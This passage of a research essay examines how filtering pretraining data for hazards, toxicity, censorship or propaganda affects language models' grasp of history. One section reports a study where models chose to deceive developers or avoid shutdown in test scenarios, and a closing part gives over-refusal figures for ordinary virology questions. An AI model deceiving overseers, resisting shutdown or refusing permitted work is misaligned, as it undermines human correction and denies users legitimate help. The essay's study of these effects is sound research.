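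How much this matters depends on how many of the 1,273 questions are historical, and neither experiment's results list those separately. The 12.9-point drop under the strong filter amounts to 164 questions. If 60 questions were historical, and the filtered model lost those at the same rate as the rest, about eight of the 164 would be historical. That would be a minor flaw in WMDP as a measure of hazard, but a larger one if developers tuned their filters to the benchmark.

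Fixing this would take little work, because WMDP's questions are public. A historian could read them all in a day or two and mark the ones that ask about past events or how to study them. Developers could then leave those questions out of the hazard score and report the model's score on them separately, as a measure of harm to its understanding of history. The cloze version of WMDP already omits the question about epidemics, but only because one of its answer options refers to two of the others.

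### Losses that later training may not repair

Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, so O'Brien and colleagues tested whether further training could undo the filtering. They trained their filtered models on 24,453 papers related to biological threats, in two passes totaling about 305 million tokens and 10,000 steps. The models regained some of the missing knowledge but stayed well below the unfiltered model. Further training on Wikipedia articles, with no biological focus, restored no measurable amount of that knowledge.

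If a filter removes history along with hazardous knowledge, the lost history may be just as hard to restore. If this experiment's result carries over, a university that trained a filtered model on its own archive about a state weapons program would recover only part of what an unfiltered model knows. The comparison isn't exact, because WMDP covers specialized science, while a historian could choose documents that state the missing facts plainly and repeat them many times. Still, developers can't count on a little extra training at the end to restore the missing history.

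O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering has a lasting effect on precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the corpus, but works poorly on tendencies such as producing abuse, which a model can learn from almost any part of it. Many historical facts are precise and come from few documents. If the hypothesis is right, a filter could easily remove names, dates and findings about a thinly documented event, and they would be hard to restore.

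O'Brien and colleagues also ran an unsuccessful experiment that is relevant to training models on false history. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the threat-related papers with wrong information, some of it subtle and some close to nonsense, and mixed the results into the annealing text. They hoped this would make the models' ignorance harder to undo, but found no compelling evidence that it worked better than filtering alone. Training on the false papers often raised scores on the hazard test, perhaps because it made the models more familiar with the subject. The researchers suspect that errors introduced one document at a time never produced a coherent false belief.

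This is mildly reassuring about scattered errors in a corpus, but less so about skew, because a filter's errors aren't random. If it always deletes court judgments and keeps denials, the remaining documents are consistent with one another, unlike the false papers.

### A history test for the released models

O'Brien and colleagues used the same general tests in the 2026 conference version of their paper, and none of them isolates history, law or news. But they also released the models, which makes it much easier to run an experiment that does. The compute contract for all their training runs came to $476,000, while questioning the finished models would cost very little.

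Because this filter targeted biology, the questions would need to cover history that involves biology. Good subjects would be the 1918 influenza pandemic, the eradication of smallpox, the 2001 anthrax letters, state biological weapons programs and the social history of COVID-19. The Tokyo subway attack would be a poor choice because sarin is a chemical weapon. Each question would need a matching question about an equally well-documented event that didn't involve biology. The unfiltered model would also have to answer a fair share of the questions correctly.

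Under the same assumption as in the table, a researcher would need about 940 questions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point drop, or about 235 for a ten-point drop. The released models also let a researcher check whether the drop grows as more data is filtered out. Filtering removed 0.94 percent of one model's main corpus and 8.42 percent of another's. If knowledge of the 1918 pandemic fell a little in the first model and a lot in the second, while knowledge of the partner events stayed level in both, filtering would be the likely cause. If it fell in neither, that would be the first direct evidence that a filter can remove hazardous biology without reducing a model's knowledge of the related history.

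### Whether a filter can stay narrow in larger models

Even if tests showed that filtering did little harm to the Deep Ignorance models' knowledge of history, it might do more harm to more capable models, which tend to know more obscure history. The unfiltered Deep Ignorance model scored 52.79 percent on the full WMDP biology test, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a similarly sized model trained on far more text, scored 72.43 percent. The leading models of 2026 are much more capable than either.

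There is also a serious argument that filtering can't be that precise. A capable model can reason from general science and look things up, so deleting only the text that is directly about weapons may barely limit it. A developer would also have to delete much of ordinary biology and chemistry. A commenter made a version of this argument on a page of short posts by O'Brien (2026), who led the training of the Deep Ignorance models. The commenter argued that a model with no instructions for a bomb might still work them out from physics, unless its developer removed the physics too or weakened the model's ability to reason. In describing GRAM, an experimental method for controlling access to dual-use abilities, Anthropic concedes that some of these abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly.

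Chen and colleagues' results fit this argument fairly well. Their filter had a small effect, and when they made it more aggressive, the model got worse at harmless chemistry and biology first.

O'Brien and colleagues' filters brought a model to about the level of guessing on the cloze test, with only minor effects on school and college biology. For the weak filter, it helped to replace deleted annealing documents with harmless ones on neighboring subjects. They think better classifiers can reduce the filters' remaining mistakes, which they don't consider inherent to filtering. Scale may also help, since *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that removing individual tokens became more effective as models grew, though only up to 1.8 billion parameters.

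The reply holds for a 6.9-billion-parameter model answering biology exam questions, but no published scaling trend extends it to a model that can search the web and work on a problem for hours. O'Brien has since become less confident, and in the fall of 2026 worried that the paper had painted "a too rosy picture" of filtering, because attackers can still retrain an open-weight model or give it the missing documents. O'Brien wrote that aggressive filtering might work for a time but would not keep working as models improved.

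O'Brien discussed this trend in terms of security, but it is also bad for history. A sufficiently capable model might use physics and chemistry to work out technical knowledge that a filter removed, but it could not work out a court's findings or a survivor's memories that way. As models improve, a filter could therefore protect less while removing as much of the historical record as before. Filtering more broadly in response would remove even more of it. O'Brien advises investing in making models resistant to tampering, which might let a developer keep more of the record in the training data.

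## Models trained without offensive, censored or one-sided text

The dual-use experiments measured whether filtered models had lost facts. Skew and sanitization are harder to measure, because a model can know the facts about an event and still get the emphasis wrong or leave out the violence. The closest evidence comes from studies in which the missing text was offensive or came from one side of a political dispute. Only some of these studies deleted text from an otherwise identical corpus. Others added one-sided text or compared corpora written by different people under different laws, so they are weaker evidence about filtering.

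### Toxicity filters and the ability to recognize abuse

For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues pretrained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on differently filtered text. The models are small and old, but the comparisons are still useful. To filter for toxicity, the researchers took a version of C4 made without its word-list filter, scored every document with Perspective API, and deleted those that scored above a threshold. They also tried an inverse filter, which deleted the *least* toxic documents, and a set of quality filters.

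They then finetuned each model on question-answering tests from several domains. The table gives the percentage change in performance compared with a model trained on all the text. The last column also covers some domains not shown here.

| What the filter removed | Text kept | Wikipedia | Web | Books | Biomedicine | All domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | −1.0 | −0.4 | +0.2 | −0.5 | +0.2 |
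| Toxicity above 0.9 | 95% | −2.2 | −1.1 | −0.6 | −3.0 | −0.7 |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | −2.1 | −1.4 | +0.1 | −2.9 | −1.2 |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | −4.2 | −2.4 | −0.9 | −3.3 | −2.0 |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | −3.8 | −4.4 | −1.4 | −2.5 | −2.7 |
| The least toxic text | 92% | +0.4 | −1.4 | +3.8 | +0.7 | +1.7 |
| Low-quality text (strictest filter) | 46% | −1.2 | +0.8 | −6.7 | +1.7 | +0.7 |

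Longpre and colleagues note that the losses from toxicity filtering may come partly from having less text to train on. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because the strictest quality filter removed more than half the text and the average still rose. Deleting 39 percent of the documents at random would have been a better control for the strictest toxicity filter.

The lower scores on Wikipedia questions suggest that the deleted pages contained something useful for neutral subjects too. However, many of these tests supply a passage containing the answer, so they measure reading comprehension more than memory. A model could do well on them even if it knew much less history.

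Models trained on heavily filtered text produced the least toxic output, as intended, but they were also the worst at recognizing toxic text. On every recognition test, the best model was the one trained on data from which the least toxic documents had been removed. All the models had been finetuned on labelled examples of abuse before these tests, so finetuning didn't fully make up for what the toxicity filter had removed.

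Longpre and colleagues found a similar effect when they removed whole sources, one at a time, from the Pile, another large training corpus. Removing books lowered toxic output by 6.2 percent and recognition by 1.3 percent. Books were the most toxic source by Perspective's scores, but they were also long, readable and well edited. Removing Wikipedia raised toxic output by 4.2 percent.

Recognizing toxic language matters for studying history because so many sources are prejudiced. A student who shows a model the Virginia newspaper column about a Black candidate for Congress needs it to detect the contempt as well as the slur. Longpre and colleagues tested models mostly on modern statements about social groups, so their result may not apply to nineteenth-century newspapers. If it does, a toxicity filter would make a model worse at interpreting such sources even when the user supplies the full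 text.

### How a clean corpus could produce sanitized history

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that has seen more abuse is easier to correct afterward. They trained models of about a billion parameters on roughly 20 billion tokens of C4 plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abusive text. The forum's share of the corpus ranged from 0 to 25 percent in steps of five percentage points. The amount of C4 text stayed the same, so a smaller supply of clean text can't explain the results.

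To see how the models represented toxicity, the researchers used *probes*, simple classifiers that use the numbers a network computes while processing a text to predict, in this case, whether people had labelled the text toxic. Probes on the model with 25 percent forum text were about one percentage point more accurate on average. More importantly, that model had more components on which the probes were highly accurate, and the researchers later adjusted these components to reduce toxic output.

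They explain this with a measure they call *entanglement*. A network can represent a concept as a direction in the space of its internal numbers. It has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. If *v* is the direction of a concept, with length 1, its entanglement is its largest overlap with any other concept:

E(i) = max over j ≠ i of |v(i) · v(j)|

An entanglement of 0 means that a concept's direction is perpendicular to all the others, and 1 means that it coincides with another or points exactly the opposite way. In a toy network that had to represent 12 patterns in four dimensions, a pattern that was rare in training was more entangled than the others. As the researchers made it more common, its entanglement dropped toward theirs. Training on text with little abuse may therefore leave a model without a distinct concept of abuse.

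The researchers then tried *steering*, which shifts some of the model's internal numbers away from the toxic direction while it generates text. Perspective API scored the toxicity of the output from 0 to 100. Loss measures how badly a model predicts ordinary web text.

| Training text | Steering | Toxicity of output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | Weak | 36.3 | 2.63 |
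| C4 only | Strong | 19.8 | 2.88 |
| 10% forum text | None | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| 10% forum text | Weak | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| 10% forum text | Strong | 2.6 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained with 4chan text was more toxic than the C4 model. Weak steering made it much less toxic than the C4 model, with almost no increase in loss. Strong steering reduced its toxicity further but raised its perplexity on ordinary text from about 14 to 25. DPO, a common method of training on preferred answers, also worked better on the model with forum text, reducing its toxicity to 27.5, compared with 38.9 for the C4 model. With ordinary finetuning, its advantage was small, at 37.6 against 39.3. Toxicity after steering was lowest when forum text made up 10 percent of the training data and rose at higher shares, though the best share would probably differ for a larger model.

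These results suggest one way filtering could lead a model to sanitize history. If a filter deletes many reports of abuse along with the abuse itself, the model trains on few detailed accounts of massacres, so its own accounts tend to resemble the blander ones that remain. If the model also represents insults, threats and descriptions of injury in overlapping directions, later training to avoid insults may teach it to avoid describing injuries too. It might then call the Tokyo attack "a chemical incident" even though it could name the cult if asked directly.

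No one has tested whether models steered away from toxic output still describe historical violence fully. Li, Chen and colleagues measured toxicity with Perspective API, which scored a sentence from the Supreme Court's opinion in *Loving* as more toxic than one from *Dred Scott*. The steered models' low scores could mean that they insulted people less, or that they described violence more vaguely. Asking them for full accounts of attacks, and checking whether they include the perpetrators, the dead and the survivors' injuries, would show which. If the accounts stayed complete, developers would have a good reason to leave more offensive text in the corpus and correct the model's offensive output later.

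### Leaving the prejudices of the past in

A model trained only on text written before a cutoff date, such as the 1913 model that Luo and colleagues built, keeps the prejudices of its period. Such a model could help a historian explore which arguments, including racist ones, a newspaper reader of the time would have found familiar, and removing the racism would defeat that purpose.

A model trained only on text up to 1913 would be a poor substitute for the people of that time. It learned from what publishers printed, libraries kept and someone later scanned, and many people had little chance to publish anything. It also lacks all later scholarship, so it can reproduce a prejudice but not what later historians found out about it. A general-purpose model needs both old newspaper columns and the histories that explain them. A toxicity filter might delete both, since historians quote the words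 they criticize.

Replacing an old web crawl with a new one can also weaken a model's grasp of the recent past, even without a filter for offensive text. Longpre and colleagues trained four models on web text collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, then tested them on news, tweets and scientific papers from different years. Each year between the pretraining text and the test text lowered scores by about 0.4 points on average, and by 0.6 to 0.7 points on news. Models trained on text up to 2022 did worse on material from the Obama years than models trained on older text, even after finetuning on text from those years. The loss was smaller than for models tested on text newer than their training data.

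### Two Chinese encyclopedias

Political censorship resembles a hazard filter more than a toxicity filter does, because it targets particular subjects. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) compared Chinese Wikipedia, which China blocks, with Baidu Baike, a much larger encyclopedia run by a Chinese company under the state's rules. Baidu Baike had no page on the 1989 crackdown on the Tiananmen Square protests (the "June 4th Incident") or on several well-known activists. When Yang and Roberts tried to create some of these pages, the site returned an error.

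The study used a set of *word embeddings* from each encyclopedia. Word embeddings represent each word as a list of numbers, and words used in similar contexts get similar lists. For a word such as "election", the study subtracted its average similarity to negative words from its average similarity to positive words. It did this first with words for stability and chaos, which are common themes in Chinese propaganda, and then with general words of praise and criticism.

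The table gives the difference between the encyclopedias in standard deviations. A positive number means Baidu Baike was more favorable. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Concept | Stability or chaos | Praise or criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06† |
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Collective action, such as protest | −0.66 | −0.09† |
| The Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 |
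| Historical events | 0.14† | 0.27 |
| People the party praises | 0.59 | 1.17 |
| People the party denounces | −0.91 | 0.50† |

(† The test did not support the expected difference.)

The associations of the historical events, including the Cultural Revolution, differed much less than those of the party or its leaders. This is some reassurance about slant, but the method can't detect omissions. It compares only words that appear in both vocabularies, so Yang and Roberts had to drop six words. If an encyclopedia barely mentions an event, the event's name will have weak associations of every kind, which can look like neutrality.

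Something similar may explain the odd result for people the party denounces. Of 18 such people, 12 had more pages linking to them on Chinese Wikipedia than on Baidu Baike, although Baidu Baike was 16 times larger. Yang and Roberts suspect that Baidu Baike had too little text about these people to give their names clear associations. A researcher who looked only for hostile language might conclude that Baidu Baike treated dissidents fairly.

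Yang and Roberts also trained classifiers to label news headlines as positive or negative, using the same labelled headlines each time and changing only the embeddings. The best type of classifier was 82.8 percent accurate with Baidu Baike's embeddings and 81.6 percent with Wikipedia's, but the mistakes differed. Classifiers using Baidu Baike's embeddings rated headlines about freedom and protest more negatively, and headlines about people the party praises more positively, than classifiers using Wikipedia's did. Headlines about historical events showed no consistent difference.

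Human labellers rated a headline about the truth behind "Communist tyranny" and China's part in the Korean War as negative. The simplest classifier also rated it negative when it used embeddings trained on Wikipedia, but positive when it used embeddings trained on Baidu Baike. Overall accuracy hid such shifts, and an average MMLU score could similarly hide worse performance on history questions.

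Yang and Roberts say that they can't isolate the effect of censorship from other differences between the encyclopedias. There are several:

- The editors are different people, with different information. Baidu Baike makes them register their real names, so some probably censor themselves before any reviewer sees their work.
- Baidu Baike accepts only government media as sources for its most sensitive pages. This adds the state's account as well as excluding others, whereas a filter only deletes.
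- Censorship also changed Chinese Wikipedia. A block in 2005 reduced contributions even from editors outside mainland China, who had lost many of their readers.

There is therefore no uncensored encyclopedia by the same editors to compare with Baidu Baike. A cleaner test would delete the subjects that Baidu Baike lacks from a copy of Chinese Wikipedia, then train one model on the full text and another on the reduced text. Any difference between the models would then come from the deletion alone. The test would be worth repeating with a modern language model, since these embeddings are much simpler.

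### State media in the training data

Researchers have since found censored media in the training data of large language models. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training corpus, for long passages from news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found matches in 1.64 percent of the documents, about 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents mentioning certain political leaders and institutions, the share was as high as 24 percent.

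Commercial models had memorized some state-media text. Given the first half of a typical phrase, they completed it correctly 3 to 10 percent of the time. Messing, one of the researchers, later repeated the test on newer models and found substantially higher rates. Part of the increase may be because newer models memorize text of all kinds better.

Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model's answers by continuing the pretraining of Llama 2, an open model, on scripted Chinese news. After only 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favorable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. Unscripted state news and ordinary Chinese web pages had a similar but smaller effect. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the one trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democracy.

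This experiment shows that one-sided text can change a model's judgments, but it probably overstates the effect the same articles would have in ordinary pretraining. Llama 2 had been trained on little Chinese text, and it was given the articles in a concentrated batch late in training. The experiment also added one-sided text, whereas a filter would skew the data by removing the other side's text.

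A recent example of deletion comes from the web itself. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) collected 118 million articles by state-owned or state-funded outlets from two large training corpora. They separated outlets whose governments control the editing, such as Russia's RT, from independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. The government-controlled outlets' share of the English-language articles rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025.

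The controlled outlets' share of pages grew early on mostly because they published more. It then jumped from about 60 to 93 percent after mid-2024, mostly because independent outlets opted out of web crawling. If the number of controlled pages had stayed constant, the number of independent pages would have had to fall to about a ninth of its earlier level to produce that jump. The independent broadcasters opted out for their own reasons, but a filter that deleted their pages and kept the controlled ones would change a training corpus in the same way.

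These figures are based on 2025 labels for every year, and those labels count Voice of America and other US government broadcasters as controlled. With 2022 labels, the share still rises from 33 to 82 percent. State media of both kinds made up only 0.19 percent of the English corpus in 2025, and the comparison excludes private newspapers. The danger is greater in languages with little other text. State media supplied 17.8 percent of the Uyghur pages, and more than half of those came from controlled outlets. A filter that removed independent reports about Uyghurs for mentioning terrorism or torture would leave a model with few accounts in that language besides those from controlled outlets.

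### Removing stories about AI

Deleting text can also change how a model expects someone to behave. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this with text about AI systems in *Alignment Pretraining*. They compared the unfiltered Deep Ignorance model with a model of the same size trained on a corpus without most discussion of AI. Their blocklist also targeted negative portrayals of other nonhuman minds, such as the murderous computer HAL 9000. It flagged 9.30 percent of the main pretraining data and 7.88 percent of the data for the later midtraining stage. The researchers repeated some of the remaining documents to keep the amount of training equal.

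The models were tested on 4,174 scenarios in which an AI assistant had to choose between two actions, one of which was misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. Two further models were trained on the unfiltered corpus plus invented documents about AI, which made up about 1 percent of their training text. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

| Training text | Scenarios based on articles | Scenarios based on textbooks |
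|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing discussion of AI made the model choose the misaligned action less often, and adding good examples had a much larger effect. The added stories resembled the article scenarios but not the textbook ones, so the improvement on the textbook scenarios shows that the model had learned more than the answers to particular questions. The effect lasted after further training as an assistant. With a prompt asking it to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples then chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time on the article scenarios, compared with 34 percent for the unfiltered model.

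Tice and colleagues report that adding the good examples lowered average performance on seven common capability tests by at most 4 percentage points, which they consider minimal. If most of the drop was in one subject, the loss there would be large, but the average wouldn't show it.

For history, the worry is that the same thing could happen with people and institutions. If a filter deleted most accounts of police torture, a model might learn to predict that police don't torture, even in cases absent from its training data. A quiz on famous cases wouldn't reveal this skew. However, Tice and colleagues tested only how an AI assistant would act, and a model's predictions about itself may be easier to change than its predictions about the police.

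The finding that adding text works better than deleting it is more encouraging. A developer worried about propaganda could add court judgments and independent histories instead of removing it. But Tice and colleagues wrote roughly 2,800 favorable documents for each article scenario. Few historical events have that many good independent accounts, and inventing more would create other problems.

### Correcting a record that is already censored

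Filtering might even improve a model's understanding of history if the original corpus is one-sided. The Latvian company Tilde made this argument for a 30-billion-parameter model covering 34 European languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company removed Russian state propaganda in two steps. Tilde first blocked websites linked to propaganda, including outlets under European Union sanctions. It then sorted the remaining Russian documents into 200 groups by vocabulary and deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This second step removed about 5 percent of the Russian documents.

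One argument for removing Russian-language text about the war in Ukraine and about gay and transgender life is that it reflects what people can safely publish, so a model trained on it would reproduce the result of censorship as if it were a consensus. Most Russian-language web text comes from Russia, where public opposition to the war can bring up to 15 years in prison and a law signed in December 2022 restricts what people can say about gay and transgender life. The model can learn about the same subjects from text in the corpus's other languages, which comes from countries where people can disagree in public.

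Filtering by a list of websites also has a practical weakness, because propaganda spreads well beyond the sites that first publish it. In the Chinese corpus that Waight and colleagues searched, only 12 percent of the documents matching state media came from known government or news sites, so a list of those sites would have missed most of them. Bergmanis and colleagues cite reports that the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian sites, published 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to influence language models more than human readers.

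Still, deleting whole topics is a blunt correction. The laws that Bergmanis and colleagues cite date from 2022, but the topic filter has no date limit, so it could also remove older, freer discussion. It can delete an exile's history of Stalin's purges along with a state newspaper's defense of them. The 5 percent figure also understates the effect on history, because the deletions fell on a few subjects and may include most of the Russian text about them. Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that the filtering may have removed social and cultural nuance.

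Text in other languages can't easily fill the gap either. Gaber and colleagues found that facts carry over poorly between English and Russian. Ukrainian and Bulgarian text might help more, because those languages share an alphabet and many words with Russian. But someone who asks the model in Russian about the war may get an uninformed answer instead of the balanced one the developers hoped for.

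A censor could use the same method for the opposite purpose. *Position* cites reports that Chinese AI companies filter their training data for "problematic" information and build lists of keywords that violate "core socialist values". The Communist Party's newspaper has developed a training corpus of approved text. Keyword lists and blocked websites are enough to remove a particular event, and better classifiers make it easier to remove a viewpoint. Filtering pretraining data this way is expensive because the censor must train a new model, but the result is harder to undo than a refusal added later.

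The essay also considers the objection that this danger is exaggerated, because governments can censor AI without these filters by banning foreign models, and courts in democracies can protect free expression. These are reasonable points about government power, but people affected by a ban can see it, while users of a filtered model can't easily tell what its developers deleted.

*Position* classifies filtering as misuse when it violates human rights, including access to information, or serves a few powerful actors at users' expense. Blocking sanctioned propaganda sites doesn't obviously do either. The topic filter is a harder case, because it may remove dissidents' accounts while targeting the state's. Tilde deserves credit for publishing which topics it deleted, which lets outsiders make this criticism. *Position* recommends this kind of openness, along with tests for suppressed information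 and a choice of competing models.

Tilde has not systematically tested for political bias, and says that suitable tests don't exist for most of the model's languages. Historians could start by writing a hundred questions about Soviet repression and the war in Ukraine and putting them to the model in Russian, Ukrainian and Latvian. To separate the effect of the topic filter from ordinary differences between languages, Tilde would need to continue training a copy of the model on the deleted Russian text. If the copy answered more questions about the purges correctly in Russian but also repeated more propaganda about the war, a filter that distinguished between the two subjects would be better than one that deleted both.

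## Methods that remove less than a whole document

A trial judgment might run to 100,000 tokens and contain one 500-token passage on how the defendants made a weapon. However accurate its classifier is, a document-level filter must either keep the whole judgment, including that passage, or remove all of it. Developers already remove parts of documents to protect privacy. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes scrubbing sensitive personal information from all of a model's pretraining data. Researchers have tried several ways of handling hazardous passages without discarding the rest of the document.

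### Hiding individual words

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford filtered individual tokens. Their models were too small to learn anything dangerous, so they used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge and tried to preserve the models' knowledge of biology, the subject most closely related to medicine.

The researchers first needed labelled tokens, which are much scarcer than labelled documents. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognizable subject. One language model described each feature and another picked out the medical ones, about 600 of which proved reliable enough to use. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. They then extended the label to neighboring tokens that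 activated at least one, so that it covered all of "insert the catheter" rather than just "catheter".

Labelling a whole corpus this way would have cost too much, so Rathi and Radford used the labels to train a small classifier. The classifier processes text forward and backward, because the words after a term like "virus" often show whether the subject is medicine or computing. Its F1 score on web text was 0.89.

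They then tried two ways of treating the marked tokens. *Loss masking* lets the model read a marked token but never trains it to predict that token. *Removal* also replaces the token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

Masking and removal could have different effects on a model's knowledge of history. Suppose a filter marks "sarin" in a sentence saying that a cult released sarin on the Tokyo subway. With masking, the model still reads "sarin" before it predicts "Tokyo", so it may learn to name the city when someone asks about sarin. But it isn't trained to produce the word "sarin" there, so it may fail when someone asks what the cult released. With removal, it can't learn either answer from that sentence.

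Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At 521 million parameters, they compared filters that removed 3 to 50 percent of all tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced biology ability less than document filtering did. For the largest models, they calculated that an unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as the document-filtered model with about a thirtieth of the compute, and as well as the token-filtered model with less than a seven-thousandth. The token-filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams and slightly below unfiltered models on biology. Their average score on the non-STEM subjects of MMLU, which include history and law, did not noticeably fall.

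Glarou and Jaggi compared the two kinds of filter on their own models. For the largest, which had a billion parameters, each filter removed a fifth of all tokens. Token filtering raised the loss by 3.04 on medical questions and 1.01 on biology questions, while document filtering raised it by 1.27 and 0.44. With both filters, biology loss therefore rose about a third as much as medical loss. This doesn't contradict Rathi and Radford, who compared filters at equal medical loss, but it suggests that a thorough token filter can hurt a neighboring subject more than a less thorough document filter does. For a filter aimed at chemical weapons, the history of those weapons would be a neighboring subject.

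A perfect token filter would hide 500 of the judgment's 100,000 tokens and keep the rest, including the findings on guilt and motive. Even an imperfect one would do less damage to long documents. The biology filter described earlier can delete a whole book over one false alarm, whereas a token filter with a 1 percent error rate would hide about one word in a hundred.

This classifier marks text by subject, regardless of whether the text gives instructions or reports an event. One of its training documents is a news item in which a World Health Organization official says that leishmaniasis is spreading in Syria because the war has disrupted sanitation. A filter that hid the medical words would leave the text about the war but hide one of the war's consequences. A chemical weapons filter built the same way would hide "sarin" in every news report, court judgment and memorial speech.

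A document filter would probably miss some of these, such as a long history that names sarin once. A token filter could leave the model with thousands of accounts in which a cult released an unnamed substance on the Tokyo subway. This would sanitize the history more consistently than a document filter is likely to. Token filtering is good at removing instructions because it is thorough, but for the same reason it risks removing names such as sarin from historical accounts.

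It might be better to mark tokens by their effect on what the model learns. *Bergson* (2026), which describes a software library for tracing a model's abilities to its training data, estimates how much each token helped a model answer WMDP's biology questions. Filtering by these estimates raised the model's loss on the test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for filtering at random. A similar filter for chemistry could keep the word "sarin" in a news report that didn't help the model learn how to produce it. However, if the hazard test included historical questions, the filter would also remove text that helped the model answer them.

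Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of their classifier's labels and found that even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. They could compensate by lowering the threshold until the filter caught nearly all medical text, because larger models relearned much of the harmless material from what was left. Such relearning helps less with rare historical facts, which may appear nowhere else, and the more aggressive filters lowered performance overall. A token classifier trained on labels for whole sentences was only slightly worse, so a chemist and a historian could mark sentences together, which is much more practical than marking tokens.

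Mistaken removals would also be hard to undo. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with token removal needed about nine times as much medical text as a document-filtered one to catch up with the unfiltered model. Glarou and Jaggi found a smaller difference, about twofold, at one billion parameters.

The filtered models also did not reliably detect gaps in their knowledge. Asked about medicine, one called bone cysts a type of bacteria. Rathi and Radford were able to train the models to refuse medical questions, and this training worked better after token removal than on an unfiltered model. But they suspect the models had learned to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones, and the models were poor at telling one medical field from another. Such a model would probably refuse a question about the victims of sarin as readily as one about making it.

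### Confining hazardous knowledge to parts that can be deleted

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, let the model learn from hazardous text but try to control where in the network the learning takes place. Their method has four steps:

1. Before training, the developer reserves a small part of every layer for the hazardous subject. In the main experiment, this was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units.
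2. Text labelled hazardous changes only the reserved part. When the model trains on text labelled safe, the reserved part is switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it.
3. Text with no clear label trains the whole network as usual.
4. After training, the developer sets the reserved part to zero.

The third step reduces the effect of hazardous text that a classifier misses. Once the reserved part has started to specialize, unlabelled hazardous text mostly changes that part too. Shilov and colleagues tested this on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model had about as much knowledge of Spanish as an ordinary model trained on fewer than a million Spanish tokens, whereas a filter that missed the same text would have let the model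 learn from all 144 million.

A developer could therefore leave the judgment unlabelled. If the method worked as well as it did for Spanish, the passage on making the weapon would mostly train the reserved part of the model, and the findings on guilt and motive would train the rest. But if the classifier labelled the whole judgment hazardous, all of it would train the reserved part, and deleting that part would remove most of what the model had learned from the judgment. The method helps when the classifier misses hazardous text, but false alarms are the bigger threat to a model's understanding of history. When Shilov and colleagues simulated both kinds of error, their method usually preserved performance on the text they wanted to keep less well than filtering did.

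The researchers also removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. This is a better test of mixed documents, because articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment contain some biology. A weak filter deleted only the biology articles, and a strict one also deleted articles on these related subjects. The table gives each penalty as a share of training compute, so a 5 percent penalty means that an unfiltered model trained with 5 percent less compute would have done as well.

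| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | Culture, geography, history and society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Localization | 99% | 38% | 5% |

Localization removed the most biology and spared the neighboring subjects better than the strict filter. The weak filter removed nearly as much biology and spared those subjects far better than either. Localization is therefore preferable only for a developer who is very worried about the last few percent of biology. The filters appear to have improved the scores in the final column, which includes history, because the filtered models used the training time saved on biology for everything else. As with MMLU, such a broad average could hide a loss in the history of epidemics.

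In a further experiment, Shilov and colleagues tried to remove "Military and Warfare" while protecting the related subjects of history, biography and transportation. The results were similar. For any given loss on the subjects to be kept, localization removed more military knowledge than either filter, but its loss on those subjects was higher at the end of training.

This experiment is unusually close to the problem of filtering history, but its scoring was lenient. Wikipedia's classifier assigned each article to one category, so if it put an article on a battle under warfare, the model's ignorance of that battle counted as a success. The experiment also measured only how well the models predicted articles, not whether they could answer questions about what had happened in a war.

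### Keeping the text and marking it

A developer can also leave a hazardous passage in the corpus and mark it. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, further trained finished models on text with a special marker before each hazardous sentence. They then taught the models to answer hazardous questions when the marker was present and to refuse the same questions when it was absent. Public users never get the marker, and typing it into a question did not make the models answer.

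In a 14-billion-parameter model, this method cut accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 79.2 to 17.9 percent. Average accuracy on biology, virology and non-STEM subjects fell from 79.7 to 74.2 percent. It was 47.9 percent when the researchers only trained the model to refuse. The marked model still refused 33 of 166 ordinary virology questions, while the refusal-only model refused 97. Lee and colleagues also found that models refused more selectively when they retained more of the hazardous knowledge.

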